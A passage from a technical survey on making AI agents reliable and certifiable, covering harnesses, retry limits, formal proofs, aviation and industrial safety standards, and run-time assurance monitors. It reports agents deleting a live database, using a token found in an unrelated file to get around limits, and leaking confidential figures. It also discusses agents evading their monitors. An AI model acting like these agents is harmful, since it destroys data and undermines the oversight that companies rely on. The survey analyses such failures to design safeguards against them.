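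The first harness moved the agent through the four steps and allowed one tool in each. It checked every tool's output and retried a failed step a limited number of times before halting the run. In a second version, the model also had to list the steps and tools it would use before calling any tool, and the harness compared this list with the permitted sequence. If the list didn't conform, the harness prompted the model again, up to twice by default.

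The table shows the share of runs whose complete record matched the most common one.

| Task | Model | No harness | First harness | With checked plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit losses | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Contract clauses | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Credit losses | Gemma-3-27B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contract clauses | Gemma-3-27B | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

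According to Dhage's statistical tests, the first harness made exact repetition more common in one case and less common in two, and had no significant effect in the fourth. In an ordinary two-sided comparison of proportions, only the fall from 0.56 to 0.38 would be significant, so the other changes may be due to chance.

A stricter harness could appear to do harm because the score depended on how many of the 100 runs happened to share the most common wording of the plan. In the records, the agents in successful runs used almost the same tools, steps and outputs every time, even without a harness. The wording of the plan varied, however, with "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another.

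Checked plans removed this variation because the harness recorded a standard list of steps and tools instead of the model's own text. Plans that differed only in wording therefore produced the same record, so much of the increase from 0.42 to 1.00 reflects a change in the record rather than in what the agent did. Converting the plans from the earlier conditions to the same standard form would show how much of the improvement remains. An auditor who compares records might still value the change.

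The abstract gives a score of 1.000 in all four cases, but the results table gives 0.980 for Qwen on credit losses. In two of those 100 runs, the model never called the required tool, even after retries. By the calculation in the previous section, even 100 matching runs rule out only a deviation rate of about 3% or more, with 95% confidence.

Runs with checked plans used 15% to 17% fewer tokens than runs without a harness. Qwen also finished 14% to 25% sooner, but Gemma took 41% to 47% longer. Dhage suspects that Gemma needed more attempts to write a valid plan, but did not count the attempts.

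Each task had one correct sequence of steps, known beforehand, and ordinary code could have done either. The experiment therefore can't show how much such a harness hinders an agent when a task requires a step outside the sequence.

### Recording recoveries and blocking bad actions

Two other systems let the model choose the steps but control each action as it happens. *R-LAM* (Sureshkumar, 2026) requires the model to submit every action as a structured record listing its inputs, settings, preconditions and expected effects. The harness checks the record before it runs anything. If an action fails, the harness keeps the failure in the log and links any recovery to it. In the invoice job, the agent could still choose April, but the log would show a rejected row followed by a changed date.

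Sureshkumar tested three versions of a five-step analysis of breast cancer data: a script, a free agent and an agent under R-LAM. All three reached the same accuracy. R-LAM and the script received full marks for replay, and the free agent received none. But R-LAM's replay returns stored outputs without rerunning anything, so this result mainly shows that R-LAM kept a log and the free agent did not.

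The evidence for repeatability is also weak. Sureshkumar ran each experiment only 5 to 10 times, and an agent that deviates in a quarter of its runs would still have a 6% chance of producing ten identical runs. In one published score, the free agent gets credit for preserving its failures, which contradicts Sureshkumar's statement that this agent kept no structured record of them.

In *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, Xu, Wen and Li (2026) tried to make agents succeed more often rather than behave identically on every run. They built Life-Harness by having GPT-5.5 search records of past runs for recurring failures and write additions to the harness: clearer rules for tools, short procedures for common subtasks, checks on actions before they run, and warnings when an agent is stuck in a loop. The team kept a change only if it raised accuracy on training tasks, and froze the harness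 before the final test.

An action check can correct an obvious formatting error, or it can block the action and tell the model why. It should block an action that contains the date 04/03/2026, because the date could mean April 3 or March 4.

Xu and colleagues developed the harness with Qwen3-4B, a very small model, and then tried it with 17 others. It improved results in 132 of the 144 combinations of model and environment. On three customer-service benchmarks, Qwen3-4B's average success rate rose from 36.3% to 71.0%. Its pass^3, the share of tasks it solved three times in a row, rose from 12.5% to 57.5%, or from about a third of its average success rate to about four fifths. That makes it a steadier agent, although the team did not compare the steps it took. The leading models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained much less, improving by 2.8 to 4.4 percentage points on average.

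An incomplete harness can be worse than none. If the harness lacked its action checks, Qwen3-4B's success rate on the airline tasks would be about 23%, compared with 60% with the full harness and 35% with no harness. Meta-Harness, a rival method that also rewrites the harness automatically, lowered the same agent's success rate to 11.7%.

### Practitioners who moved work into code

In *Building an internal agent*, Will Larson describes a case at the company Imprint. Colleagues posted code changes in a chat channel for others to review. An agent read the last ten messages, looked up each change and marked those that were already merged or closed. Sometimes it marked a change that was still open, and then nobody reviewed it. Even occasional errors made the marks useless, because colleagues could no longer trust them.

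Larson added a setting that lets a script control a job instead of the model. The script has the same tools and can still call a model for a single step. New jobs at Imprint start under the model's control, and engineers rewrite them as scripts if they prove too slow or unreliable. Claude Code can almost always do the rewrite in one attempt. Larson gives no error rates, but the case is easy to believe because a few lines of code can check whether a change has been merged.

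Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* also argues for scripts, though the company has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells a product called Agent Script. One Salesforce agent that wrote quizzes for sales staff drifted into minor technical details until the company added controls.

The same essay also gives an example of a rule that was too strict. After a service agent recommended competitors' software, Salesforce told it never to mention another company's product. The agent then could not help customers connect Salesforce to software they already owned. The company replaced the rule with a general instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. The essay also says that this way of working is 6 to 10 times faster than traditional coding, but doesn't explain how this was measured.

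### Limits on recovery

Engineers can also let the agent recover from errors but limit how far a recovery can go. The table shows how five common limits would change what happens when the database rejects the date 04/03/2026.

| Limit | In the invoice job | Does the wrong month still get in? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded retries | The harness ends the run after three failed attempts at a row | Yes, because the database accepts the first converted date |
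| Escalation | The agent may not change a rejected value until someone in accounts answers a question about it | No, if that person knows the supplier's format |
| Output checks | The harness compares row counts and totals, and refuses invoices dated in the future | Sometimes |
| Reversible operations | The agent writes to a holding table, and code later moves the rows to the accounts, labelled with the file's name | Yes, but the company can remove that file's rows and import them again |
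| Narrow permissions | The agent can add rows for this supplier, but can't delete anything or read stored passwords | Yes, because adding the row is allowed |

#### Retries and escalation

A retry limit mostly prevents wasted effort and repeated side effects. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes agents that write code for data pipelines and normally get three chances to revise it. The share of code that worked rose from 65% at the first attempt to 82%, 91% and 95% after one, two and three revisions, so each revision added less. "Worked" evidently means that the code ran. On a set of scientific tasks, the best model gave the right answer only 44.8% of the time.

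Retries can also increase silent failures. Suppose an attempt is correct 60% of the time. Another 35% of the time it is wrong and a check catches it, and 5% of the time it is wrong and passes the check. With one attempt, the job ends in a silent failure 5% of the time and stops visibly 35% of the time. With up to three independent attempts, the results are:

- correct: 0.60 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35²) = 88.4%
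- silent failure: 0.05 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35²) = 7.4%
- visible stop: 0.35³ = 4.3%

Retries turn most of the visible stops into successes, which is why engineers like them, but they turn some into silent failures. A better check would reduce the silent failures without giving up the successes.

Escalation can hand the problem to a person, or only to another part of the system. Khurana's system abandons a plan after repeated failures and writes a new one. In one case, an agent had to count modern cities near ancient Roman ones. It revised its code 11 times under a plan that treated the question as a simple filter. The system then replaced the plan with one that measured distances between cities, which worked.

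For the invoice job, escalation should go to a person, because the agent cannot work out what the supplier meant by replanning unless the company's records settle it. The harness should trigger the escalation, since it can detect that the database rejected a date and that the agent's next call contains a different one, while the agent may not recognize that it is guessing. Escalation delays the file until someone answers.

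#### Checks, reversibility and permissions

Simple output checks can catch errors that raise no exception. In an example from Khurana, three files of hourly measurements had no header line, so the agent's code treated the first measurements as column names and joined the files on the wrong columns. The resulting table had 260 times as many rows as it should have but otherwise looked valid. A fixed rule about row counts caught the error during a trial on 100 rows, without calling a model.

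Khurana's rules trigger a warning when a step loses at least 30% of its rows. This threshold is sensible for general data work but far too loose for invoices, since an agent could drop one in four without triggering a warning. An accounts team can require exactly one row per invoice and matching totals. It also needs a rule about dates to catch a wrong month. If the import runs in March, refusing future dates will stop an invoice misdated 3 April. But an invoice of 4 May, written 04/05/2026, could be misread as 5 April, which would pass because it is in the past.

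Reversible operations help even when nobody has foreseen the error. In Khurana's system, each agent works on a copy of the data, and the system saves the result of every completed phase so that it can go back to an earlier one. The invoice company could do the same with its holding table. It could not undo a payment sent a month late, so the reversible part has to end before the company sends any money.

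Narrow permissions would not solve the problem with the month, but they rule out the worst responses, such as turning off the date check with an administrator's password or, as happened at PocketOS, deleting a live database.

### Models that write the code in advance

A model can also do its work before the job runs. *Compiled AI* (2026) requires that the model write the workflow once, that ordinary code control every later run, and that each version pass security, syntax, execution and accuracy checks before release. The code may call a model only for a bounded task with a fixed answer format.

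For the invoice job, this brings back the import script, which makes repeatable errors and is easy to test. The script will still stop at the next unknown format, but it is now faster to repair. A model can draft a new parser within minutes, and an engineer can review it before it touches the accounts.

The code can come from records of successful agent runs. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) points out that a plain script is likely to break the first time someone words a request differently. It therefore examines which steps can become code, which need a model to choose from limited options, and which need free text.

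If the agent chose April in every recorded run, carelessly converting those runs into a workflow would make that mistake permanent. *TraceCompiler* (2026) guards against a related error. It makes one step depend on another only if the records prove that a value could only have come from that other step. The model still makes any open choices, and in one case *TraceCompiler* refused to produce a workflow.

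*Auto* (2026) tries to keep the agent's adaptability as well. A statistical guard compares each new input with those the code can handle and passes unfamiliar ones back to the original agent. The agent's response then becomes material for the next version of the code. This makes routine nights deterministic, but the file with strange dates would go straight to the agent, which might guess. A company that wants fail-stop behaviour could have the guard alert a person instead. (The next section covers monitors that do the reverse of Auto and hand control to a simpler program.)

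### Machine-checked proofs

Engineers can also prove mathematically that ordinary code has a certain property. Until recently, this took experts years, so they did it for very little software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

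The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it has tried. The project turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements about every possible input up to 64 megabytes, and Claude wrote the proofs, as OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains. The proofs total about 180 million lines for Rocq, a proof checker. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one that let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

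Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models unusually well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. It therefore doesn't matter if the model writes a different proof each time, or a wrong one. The checker is a small program that experts have verified, so retries are safe here, unlike in the earlier calculation, where 5% of attempts were wrong and passed. The proof may still establish the wrong statement.

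According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project's proofs show that 239 test programs, run from their entry points in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux system, finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs do not cover larger inputs, uses of the libraries that the tests never reach, or real machines that differ from the model.

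These proofs also don't establish that the output is right. A database that reads an invoice date of 04/03/2026 as 3 April instead of 4 March doesn't crash, so a proof of this kind could still hold. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Their employer sells such work, but the invoice example supports their argument.

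The company could ask for a stronger proof, for example that every invoice in a file produces exactly one row with the same amount, and that a date outside the supplier's registered format stops the import and leaves the accounts unchanged. A model could plausibly write such an importer today and prove that it has these properties. But if the supplier switched from month-first to day-first dates without telling anyone, 04/03/2026 would still fit the registered format, and the importer would record the wrong month even though the proof still held.

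A company that leaves its agent free to decide can apply the same methods to the harness around it. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal description of Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. The work led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and timing errors, but it did not prove the toolkit correct. A proof about a harness could be very useful because it might establish, for example, that no payment goes out without a person's approval, whatever text the model produces.

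## Certifying software whose behaviour varies

A company can decide for itself how many invoice errors to tolerate, but an aviation authority has to approve an aircraft's design before the aircraft carries passengers. The authority wants evidence that people outside the company can check. For software, most of that evidence assumes that engineers wrote down what the program should do and that the program will keep doing it.

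### What DO-178C asks for

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA published in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to show that software is fit to fly. The standard sorts software by the worst effect a failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (none). Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, while level D software has to meet 26.

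Many of these objectives concern requirements. Engineers write down what the software must do, then refine this until a programmer could write the code without further information. They must also trace every piece of code to a requirement, and every requirement to the code and tests that cover it.

The tests come from the requirements too. Engineers then measure how much of the code the tests execute. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, every decision must also come out both ways. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software may deploy the thrust reversers only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. A decision with *n* conditions needs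 at least *n* + 1 tests.

Measuring coverage in this way lets a certifier find behaviour that nobody asked for. If the tests cover every requirement but never execute a certain line, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

Finally, the evidence applies only to one configuration, meaning the exact versions of the code, its data and the tools that built it. If engineers change any of these, they have to work out which evidence no longer holds and produce it again.

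The old import script could easily meet these demands. The rule about dates is a requirement, the parser implements it, and a test with the date 04/03/2026 executes the branch that stops the job.

### Frozen models, agents and models that keep learning

A frozen model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, no longer change. An example is a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. An agent may also use a frozen model, but the agent chooses its own steps. A third kind of component keeps changing its weights in service.

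| Demand | Frozen model | Frozen model acting as an agent | Model that keeps learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | Needs a substitute: stated conditions of use and measured accuracy | Engineers can limit the results, but can't specify each response | Must also limit how the model may change |
| Code traced to requirements | Met for the ordinary code, but the weights need a substitute | Fails for improvised recoveries | Fails for whatever the model learns later |
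| Tests with measured coverage | Needs a substitute: coverage of the conditions of use | Covers the harness, but not the choices made inside it | Covers only the version tested |
| Fixed configuration | Met | Met for the model and harness, but not for live data and saved notes | Fails, unless each update counts as a new version |

A frozen model can be deterministic. A runway detector that runs alone on fixed hardware, with a fixed order of addition, gives the same output for the same image every time. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of a European aviation committee on AI, nevertheless describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the committee and its American partner, instead treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or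 incorrect and not qualified.

According to the slides, the problem is instead a lack of traceability. People design ordinary software for other people to read, and they can trace the source code to its function. Training produces a design that nobody can read directly or trace to a function.

Requirements are also difficult to define. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international report on AI in safety systems, gives the example of a system that must detect all pedestrians on the road (Bureau of Indian Standards, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024, an identical edition). Someone then has to define every kind of pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair. A workable substitute is to state the weather, distances and runways the model must handle, collect images that cover them, and set a required accuracy for each.

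Code coverage is almost useless for such a network because the network performs much the same multiplications on every image, so one picture of a runway may execute every line. Engineers can instead measure whether their test images cover the stated conditions. This is weaker evidence than tracing a line of code to a requirement, but it gives a certifier something definite to check.

Requirements tracing and code coverage stop working when an agent devises its own recovery. Suppose a certifier asks which requirement led an invoice agent to convert 04/03/2026 to 3 April. No requirement did, and no line of code contains the decision. Tests may have executed every line of the harness without the agent meeting an ambiguous date, in which case the coverage report would show 100% without covering this behaviour.

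The test plan has the same gap. An assessor's guide from The 61508 Association (2023), a British industry group, requires pass and fail criteria that list the input signals and the anticipated outputs, with their sequences and values. An engineer can't specify the sequence of a recovery that the agent hasn't devised yet, but she can set limits on the result, such as never paying an account missing from the supplier register.

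Freezing the model still leaves other parts of the agent, such as its prompts, tools and workflow, free to change. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence applies only to the exact system that engineers tested, so they must retest whatever a change to one of these parts affects. When a self-improving system makes a lasting change to itself, they would treat the result as a new version that must qualify again. A certifier could handle the resulting series of frozen models, but the system would no longer learn continuously in service.

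### Why more testing cannot fill the gap

If nobody can read the design, one could try to measure how often it fails. For catastrophic failures, the FAA's target is one per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note in their survey of reliability practice. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). By the same reasoning as for clean runs of the invoice agent, a tester who wants 95% confidence needs

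T ≥ −ln(0.05)/λ = 2.996/10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

without a failure. One aircraft would have to fly for about 342,000 years, and a thousand aircraft for 342 years each. Any change to the software could start the count again.

Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in the early 1990s in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With ten copies being tested at once, the first failure would take an average of about 114,000 years to appear. They then examined two shortcuts.

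The first approach was to extrapolate a program's reliability from the bugs already fixed. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug was fixed and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs. But the remaining bugs cause failures less often as the program improves, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

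The other shortcut was to have three teams each write a version of the same program and use the majority result. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. In the best-known test of whether failures are independent, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if they were.

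Butler and Finelli add that testing can't confirm that versions fail independently, even where that assumption looks sound. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Anyone who then assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than 300. The same problem affects agents that check each other's work.

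They allow one exception, for systems that make few decisions and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system gets one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing would take 1.3 years instead of more than a million.

The nightly invoice job looks like such a system. One failure per billion hours equals 24 failures per billion nightly runs, so showing a lower rate with 95% confidence takes about 125 million runs without a failure. If each run takes a minute, a thousand copies of the agent would finish in 87 days. But someone has to judge whether each result is right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than the run. The test would also need 125 million realistic files with the sorts of surprises that suppliers will send, and nobody has those files.

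Few office jobs need such a low failure rate. For a limit of one failure in a thousand runs, the 2,995 clean runs calculated earlier are quite feasible. This fits Littlewood's view in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels one can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case, but doubts that doing so is always practical.

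Under DO-178C, assigning a program to level A specifies how rigorously engineers must develop it, without giving it a failure rate. That choice makes sense in light of Butler and Finelli's argument, but it also means that a certifier who loses the requirements and traceability can't use a failure rate instead.

#### Giving credit for other evidence

Later researchers have tried to reduce the amount of testing required by using what the assessor already knows as evidence. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and the method makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those beliefs.

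Suppose a careful proof leaves her 90% sure that a small program never fails. Otherwise, it fails with some unknown probability *q* in each run. After *n* clean runs, the probability that the next run fails is

0.1 × q(1 − q)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ)

The most damaging *q* is about 1/*n*, because a much larger one would probably have caused a failure in the tests and a much smaller one would do little harm. At that value, the result is about 0.039/*n*, so after 1,000 clean runs the chance that the next one fails is at most about 1 in 25,000. Getting to one in a billion takes 39 million clean runs. That is far fewer than three billion, although the three billion figure is for a 95% bound on the failure rate, which is a slightly different quantity.

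The saving comes from the belief that the program may be perfect. A proof can justify that belief for a short program, but it is hard to see what could justify it for an agent that chooses its steps anew in each run.

Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that if an assessor begins with too little confidence, good test results eventually make her less confident that the system is reliable enough. Each failure also means much more testing is needed afterwards. In some scenarios, a record with no failures supports less confidence than one with a few, possibly because related tests can all miss the same weakness.

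Agent runs are often related in this way because they share a model, a server and similar files. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests*, a companion paper from the same year, warns that ignoring even slight correlation can lead to dangerously optimistic claims in the worst case. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) later derived worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure.

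### What the industrial safety standards allow

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs). At SIL 4, the strictest, a system in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

The 2010 edition of Part 3, which covers software, rates many design techniques for each level. Two of them resemble what an agent does after an error. "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" means using AI to help predict or correct faults while the system runs, and "dynamic reconfiguration" means moving the system's functions onto whatever parts still work. The standard makes no recommendation for or against either at SIL 1 and rates both "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*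 reports the same rating for AI and notes that another part of the standard comments favourably on AI for supervisory tasks in a separate channel.

Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* that a company may still use a technique rated "not recommended" if it justifies the choice. She also writes that the 2010 edition doesn't permit AI, which is stricter than the rating. Even under the rating, AI would be difficult to justify. She points out that the standard calls for simple, understandable software that does as specified each time, and that a model's training data specify its behaviour only implicitly.

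TR 5469 describes both entries as under review for future editions. The third edition is nearly finished, and voting on Part 3 closed on 13 November 2026. The main changes listed in IEC (2026) include separate guidance on data-driven systems and new requirements for regression testing, but the list mentions neither technique. The 2010 ratings remain in effect until the new edition is published, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date.

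The new edition leaves most of the detail on AI to other documents. It uses three classes of technology from TR 5469:

- Class I: engineers can apply the existing safety standards in full.
- Class II: they can't, but they can identify other methods that make up for the gaps.
- Class III: no adequate set of methods is known.

BSI, the British standards body, lists class II software in the draft of Part 1 as covered only together with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. TS 22440 is still in development. A round of committee comments on its third part, a set of examples, ended in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

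An agent that devises its own ways to recover from faults probably belongs in class III when it carries out the safety function itself. But according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the planned scope of TS 22440 also includes using a non-AI safety function to guard a system that contains AI. The agent's fault correction would then need no rating, because safety would depend on the guard.

TR 5469 is less restrictive about recovery in general than the two ratings might suggest. It accepts that an AI component may retry an operation, return to an earlier state or offer a reduced service when it is uncertain, all of which are responses that engineers choose in advance. It warns that a model which keeps improving through continued learning moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested, which undermines the evidence for the model.

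### Aviation, medical devices and the EU

Aviation's first standard for learned components is also unfinished. ARP6983, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324, drew about 1,800 comments in its first American ballot. The committee had planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE now aims for 31 December 2026.

The first issue of the standard from SAE International and EUROCAE covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before deployment. It applies to software up to level C, where a failure is "major" but neither hazardous nor catastrophic. Nothing in it would let a language model choose its own response to a fault in flight. The two organisations describe these limits as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. A later issue will cover more methods, such as reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE plans a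 report for June 2027 on the gaps in that area.

Aviation regulators make a similar distinction. EASA's March 2024 concept paper covers models that are frozen at approval, and in November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA distinguishes static "learned" AI from "learning" AI, which changes in operation, and favours gaining experience in small steps.

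The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows more change. Since December 2022, the law has allowed medical device makers to submit a predetermined change control plan with their applications. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application each time.

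For a program that finds tumours in X-ray images, the plan might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, provided that accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't fall. The model can change, even automatically, but only in ways the maker has described beforehand. Such a plan could widen the list of dates that the invoice agent may convert, but could not cover recoveries that the agent improvises.

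The EU's AI Act is less specific. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 15 requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and suggests backup or fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation. Neither article requires determinism. An agent with complete logs and tested limits could plausibly satisfy both, though the logs would not help predict what it will do.

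Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Importing invoices is not on the high-risk list, and aircraft fall mainly under aviation law, so neither article would directly govern the two main examples here.

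### Adaptive flight control before AI agents

Aviation has long been trying to certify software that adjusts itself. The X-15, an American rocket plane, climbed to the edge of space and came back into dense air at several times the speed of sound. A control movement that barely turns an aircraft in thin air can break it in dense air, so the strength of the controls' response, called the gain, had to change a great deal in a few minutes.

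The third X-15 had an adaptive system from Honeywell, the MH-96, which set the gain during flight. It raised the gain until it detected a slight oscillation, then lowered the gain. This worked well on dozens of flights.

On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the controls. The pilot, Michael Adams, probably misread an instrument and let the nose drift off course, and the plane went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin, but the plane began to pitch rapidly up and down. The MH-96 should have lowered the gain as the air became denser, but it did not while the oscillation lasted. The plane broke up, killing Adams.

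The accident had several causes, so it is poor evidence that adaptive control is unsafe in general. But it shows that an adaptive rule can work for years and then fail in a state its designers hadn't considered.

Most later aircraft used gain scheduling instead. Engineers calculate suitable gains for each combination of speed and altitude and store them in a table, and the computer looks them up in flight. The aircraft still adapts, but it uses only settings that engineers chose and tested beforehand. A gain table is therefore like a fallback. The MH-96 was closer to an improvised recovery, although its rule was far simpler than a language model.

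NASA returned to the idea in the 2000s with a modified F-15 fighter. A neural network learned during flight to compensate for simulated damage, such as a jammed tail surface. The team kept the tests within a restricted range of speeds and altitudes, and the aircraft could switch back to its conventional controls.

In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008), Stephen Jacklin of NASA's Ames Research Center described what still prevented such systems from being certified. Engineers had no agreed process. They also lacked ways to show that the learning would remain stable and settle quickly enough, or to measure how well it performed in abnormal conditions. Jacklin's proposals included software that monitors the adaptive controller during flight.

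An agent has the same gaps, but engineers have less mathematics to close them. For an adaptive controller, they can write equations for the aircraft and the learning rule, and sometimes prove that errors shrink. Nobody has comparable equations for how a language model will respond to an unfamiliar error message.

### Run-time assurance

The F-15's option of switching back is an example of run-time assurance. The best-known version is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller that nobody has fully verified normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple, verified controller if the system gets too close to danger. ASTM International has published a standard practice for using run-time assurance in aircraft (F3269).

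The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. Suppose a learned controller drives a warehouse robot at 2 metres per second, and the simple controller can only brake, at 2 metres per second squared. The monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every tenth of a second. The motor can speed the robot up by at most 1 metre per second squared. In the worst case before the next check,

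- the robot travels 2 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.205 metres and reaches 2.1 metres per second;
- it then needs 2.1²/(2 × 2) = 1.10 metres to stop.

The monitor must therefore apply the brakes if the gap is below about 1.31 metres. It needs no information about the learned controller's workings or planned actions. A certifier can check the formula, the braking code, the sensors and the switch by the usual methods, and assume the learned controller might do anything the motor allows.

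Butler and Finelli's objection to voting programs could also apply here, because the monitor might fail in the same cases as the complex controller. Littlewood and John Rushby found a partial answer in 2012. If the monitor is simple enough, assessors can ask how likely it is to contain any fault, instead of how often it fails. The chance that both fail on a given input is then at most the controller's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the monitor has a fault. If the controller fails on 1 input in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the monitor has a fault, the chance that both fail is at most 1 in 100,000.

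This reasoning doesn't require the two channels to fail independently. But the assessor's estimates of the two probabilities may be linked, for example if she misunderstood the task when she judged both channels. "Perfect" means perfect at keeping the system safe, so a guard that correctly follows an incomplete rule doesn't count.

### Run-time assurance for office and cloud agents

The robot has a safe state, standing still, and a boundary that the monitor can calculate from distance and speed. Agents in offices and cloud services often lack one or both. The cases below come from earlier sections.

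| Case | Can a simple monitor recognise the danger in time? | Is there a safe state? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The invoice agent pays an unknown bank account | Yes, by checking the supplier register | Yes: hold the payment |
| The invoice agent picks the wrong month | No, because both dates are valid | Yes: leave the file alone |
| PocketOS: the agent deletes a live database | Yes, if live volumes have a label | Yes: leave the volume in place |
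| 48,000 files: a script follows links out of the mirror | Only if the monitor checks where each link leads | Yes: leave the old mirror in place |
| Kiro: the agent deletes and rebuilds an environment | Probably, from the delete command | Unclear, because something was already wrong |
| The finance agent shares confidential figures in a summary | Only with a strict rule on where confidential data may go | Yes: withhold the summary |

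Most of these cases have a safe state, but they more often lack a clear boundary for the monitor to check. A monitor can measure the distance to an obstacle, but "the month the supplier meant" depends on what someone else intended. A second language model could judge that, but then the monitor would need certifying as well.

The time available to the monitor also differs. The robot approaches the obstacle gradually, so the monitor can let it continue until the last safe moment. PocketOS's agent destroyed the database with a single request. The monitor has to approve a request like that before it goes out, because taking over afterwards is useless. The invoice agent's holding table would give the monitor more time, because it could inspect the whole file before any row reached the accounts.

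An agent may also find a way around its monitor. A flight controller has one route to the control surfaces and doesn't search for another, but the agent at PocketOS found a token in an unrelated file. Pan and colleagues recommend treating an agent as an untrusted service account, with restricted authority and policy gates it can't waive. In practice, the agent must have no password of its own for the accounts and no way to change the monitor.

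The 61508 Association explains that, under IEC 61508, if software performs both safety and other functions, the assessor treats all of it as safety-related unless the design keeps the two adequately separate. An agent that could edit its monitor's settings would therefore become part of the safety function, and the company would have to certify the agent after all.

The backup can usually do less in an office than in an aircraft, where a backup flight controller can still land the plane. For the invoice job, the old script could process files in known formats, but it can only stop and alert someone if the format is unknown. If the agent has already done half of a task, such as moving a database to a new server, the backup also needs a verified way to finish or undo it.

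Run-time assurance could support a narrow certificate for the invoice agent. Engineers could write a requirement that no payment be sent without a registered account and a person's approval. They could trace it to a few hundred lines of monitor code, test every branch or prove the code correct, and freeze the configuration. The certificate would hold however the agent recovered from a bad date, as long as the agent could not interfere with the monitor. It would not cover whether the agent correctly assigned the invoice to March or April.

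## When stopping is safer than recovering

A monitor can rule out the worst things an agent might do, but the company still has to decide how the agent should behave within those limits. When the database rejects the date 04/03/2026, the agent can stop and alert someone, as the old script did, or convert the date and carry on. Engineers argued about this choice for decades before anyone built agents, and both sides have good evidence.

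### Processors that halt

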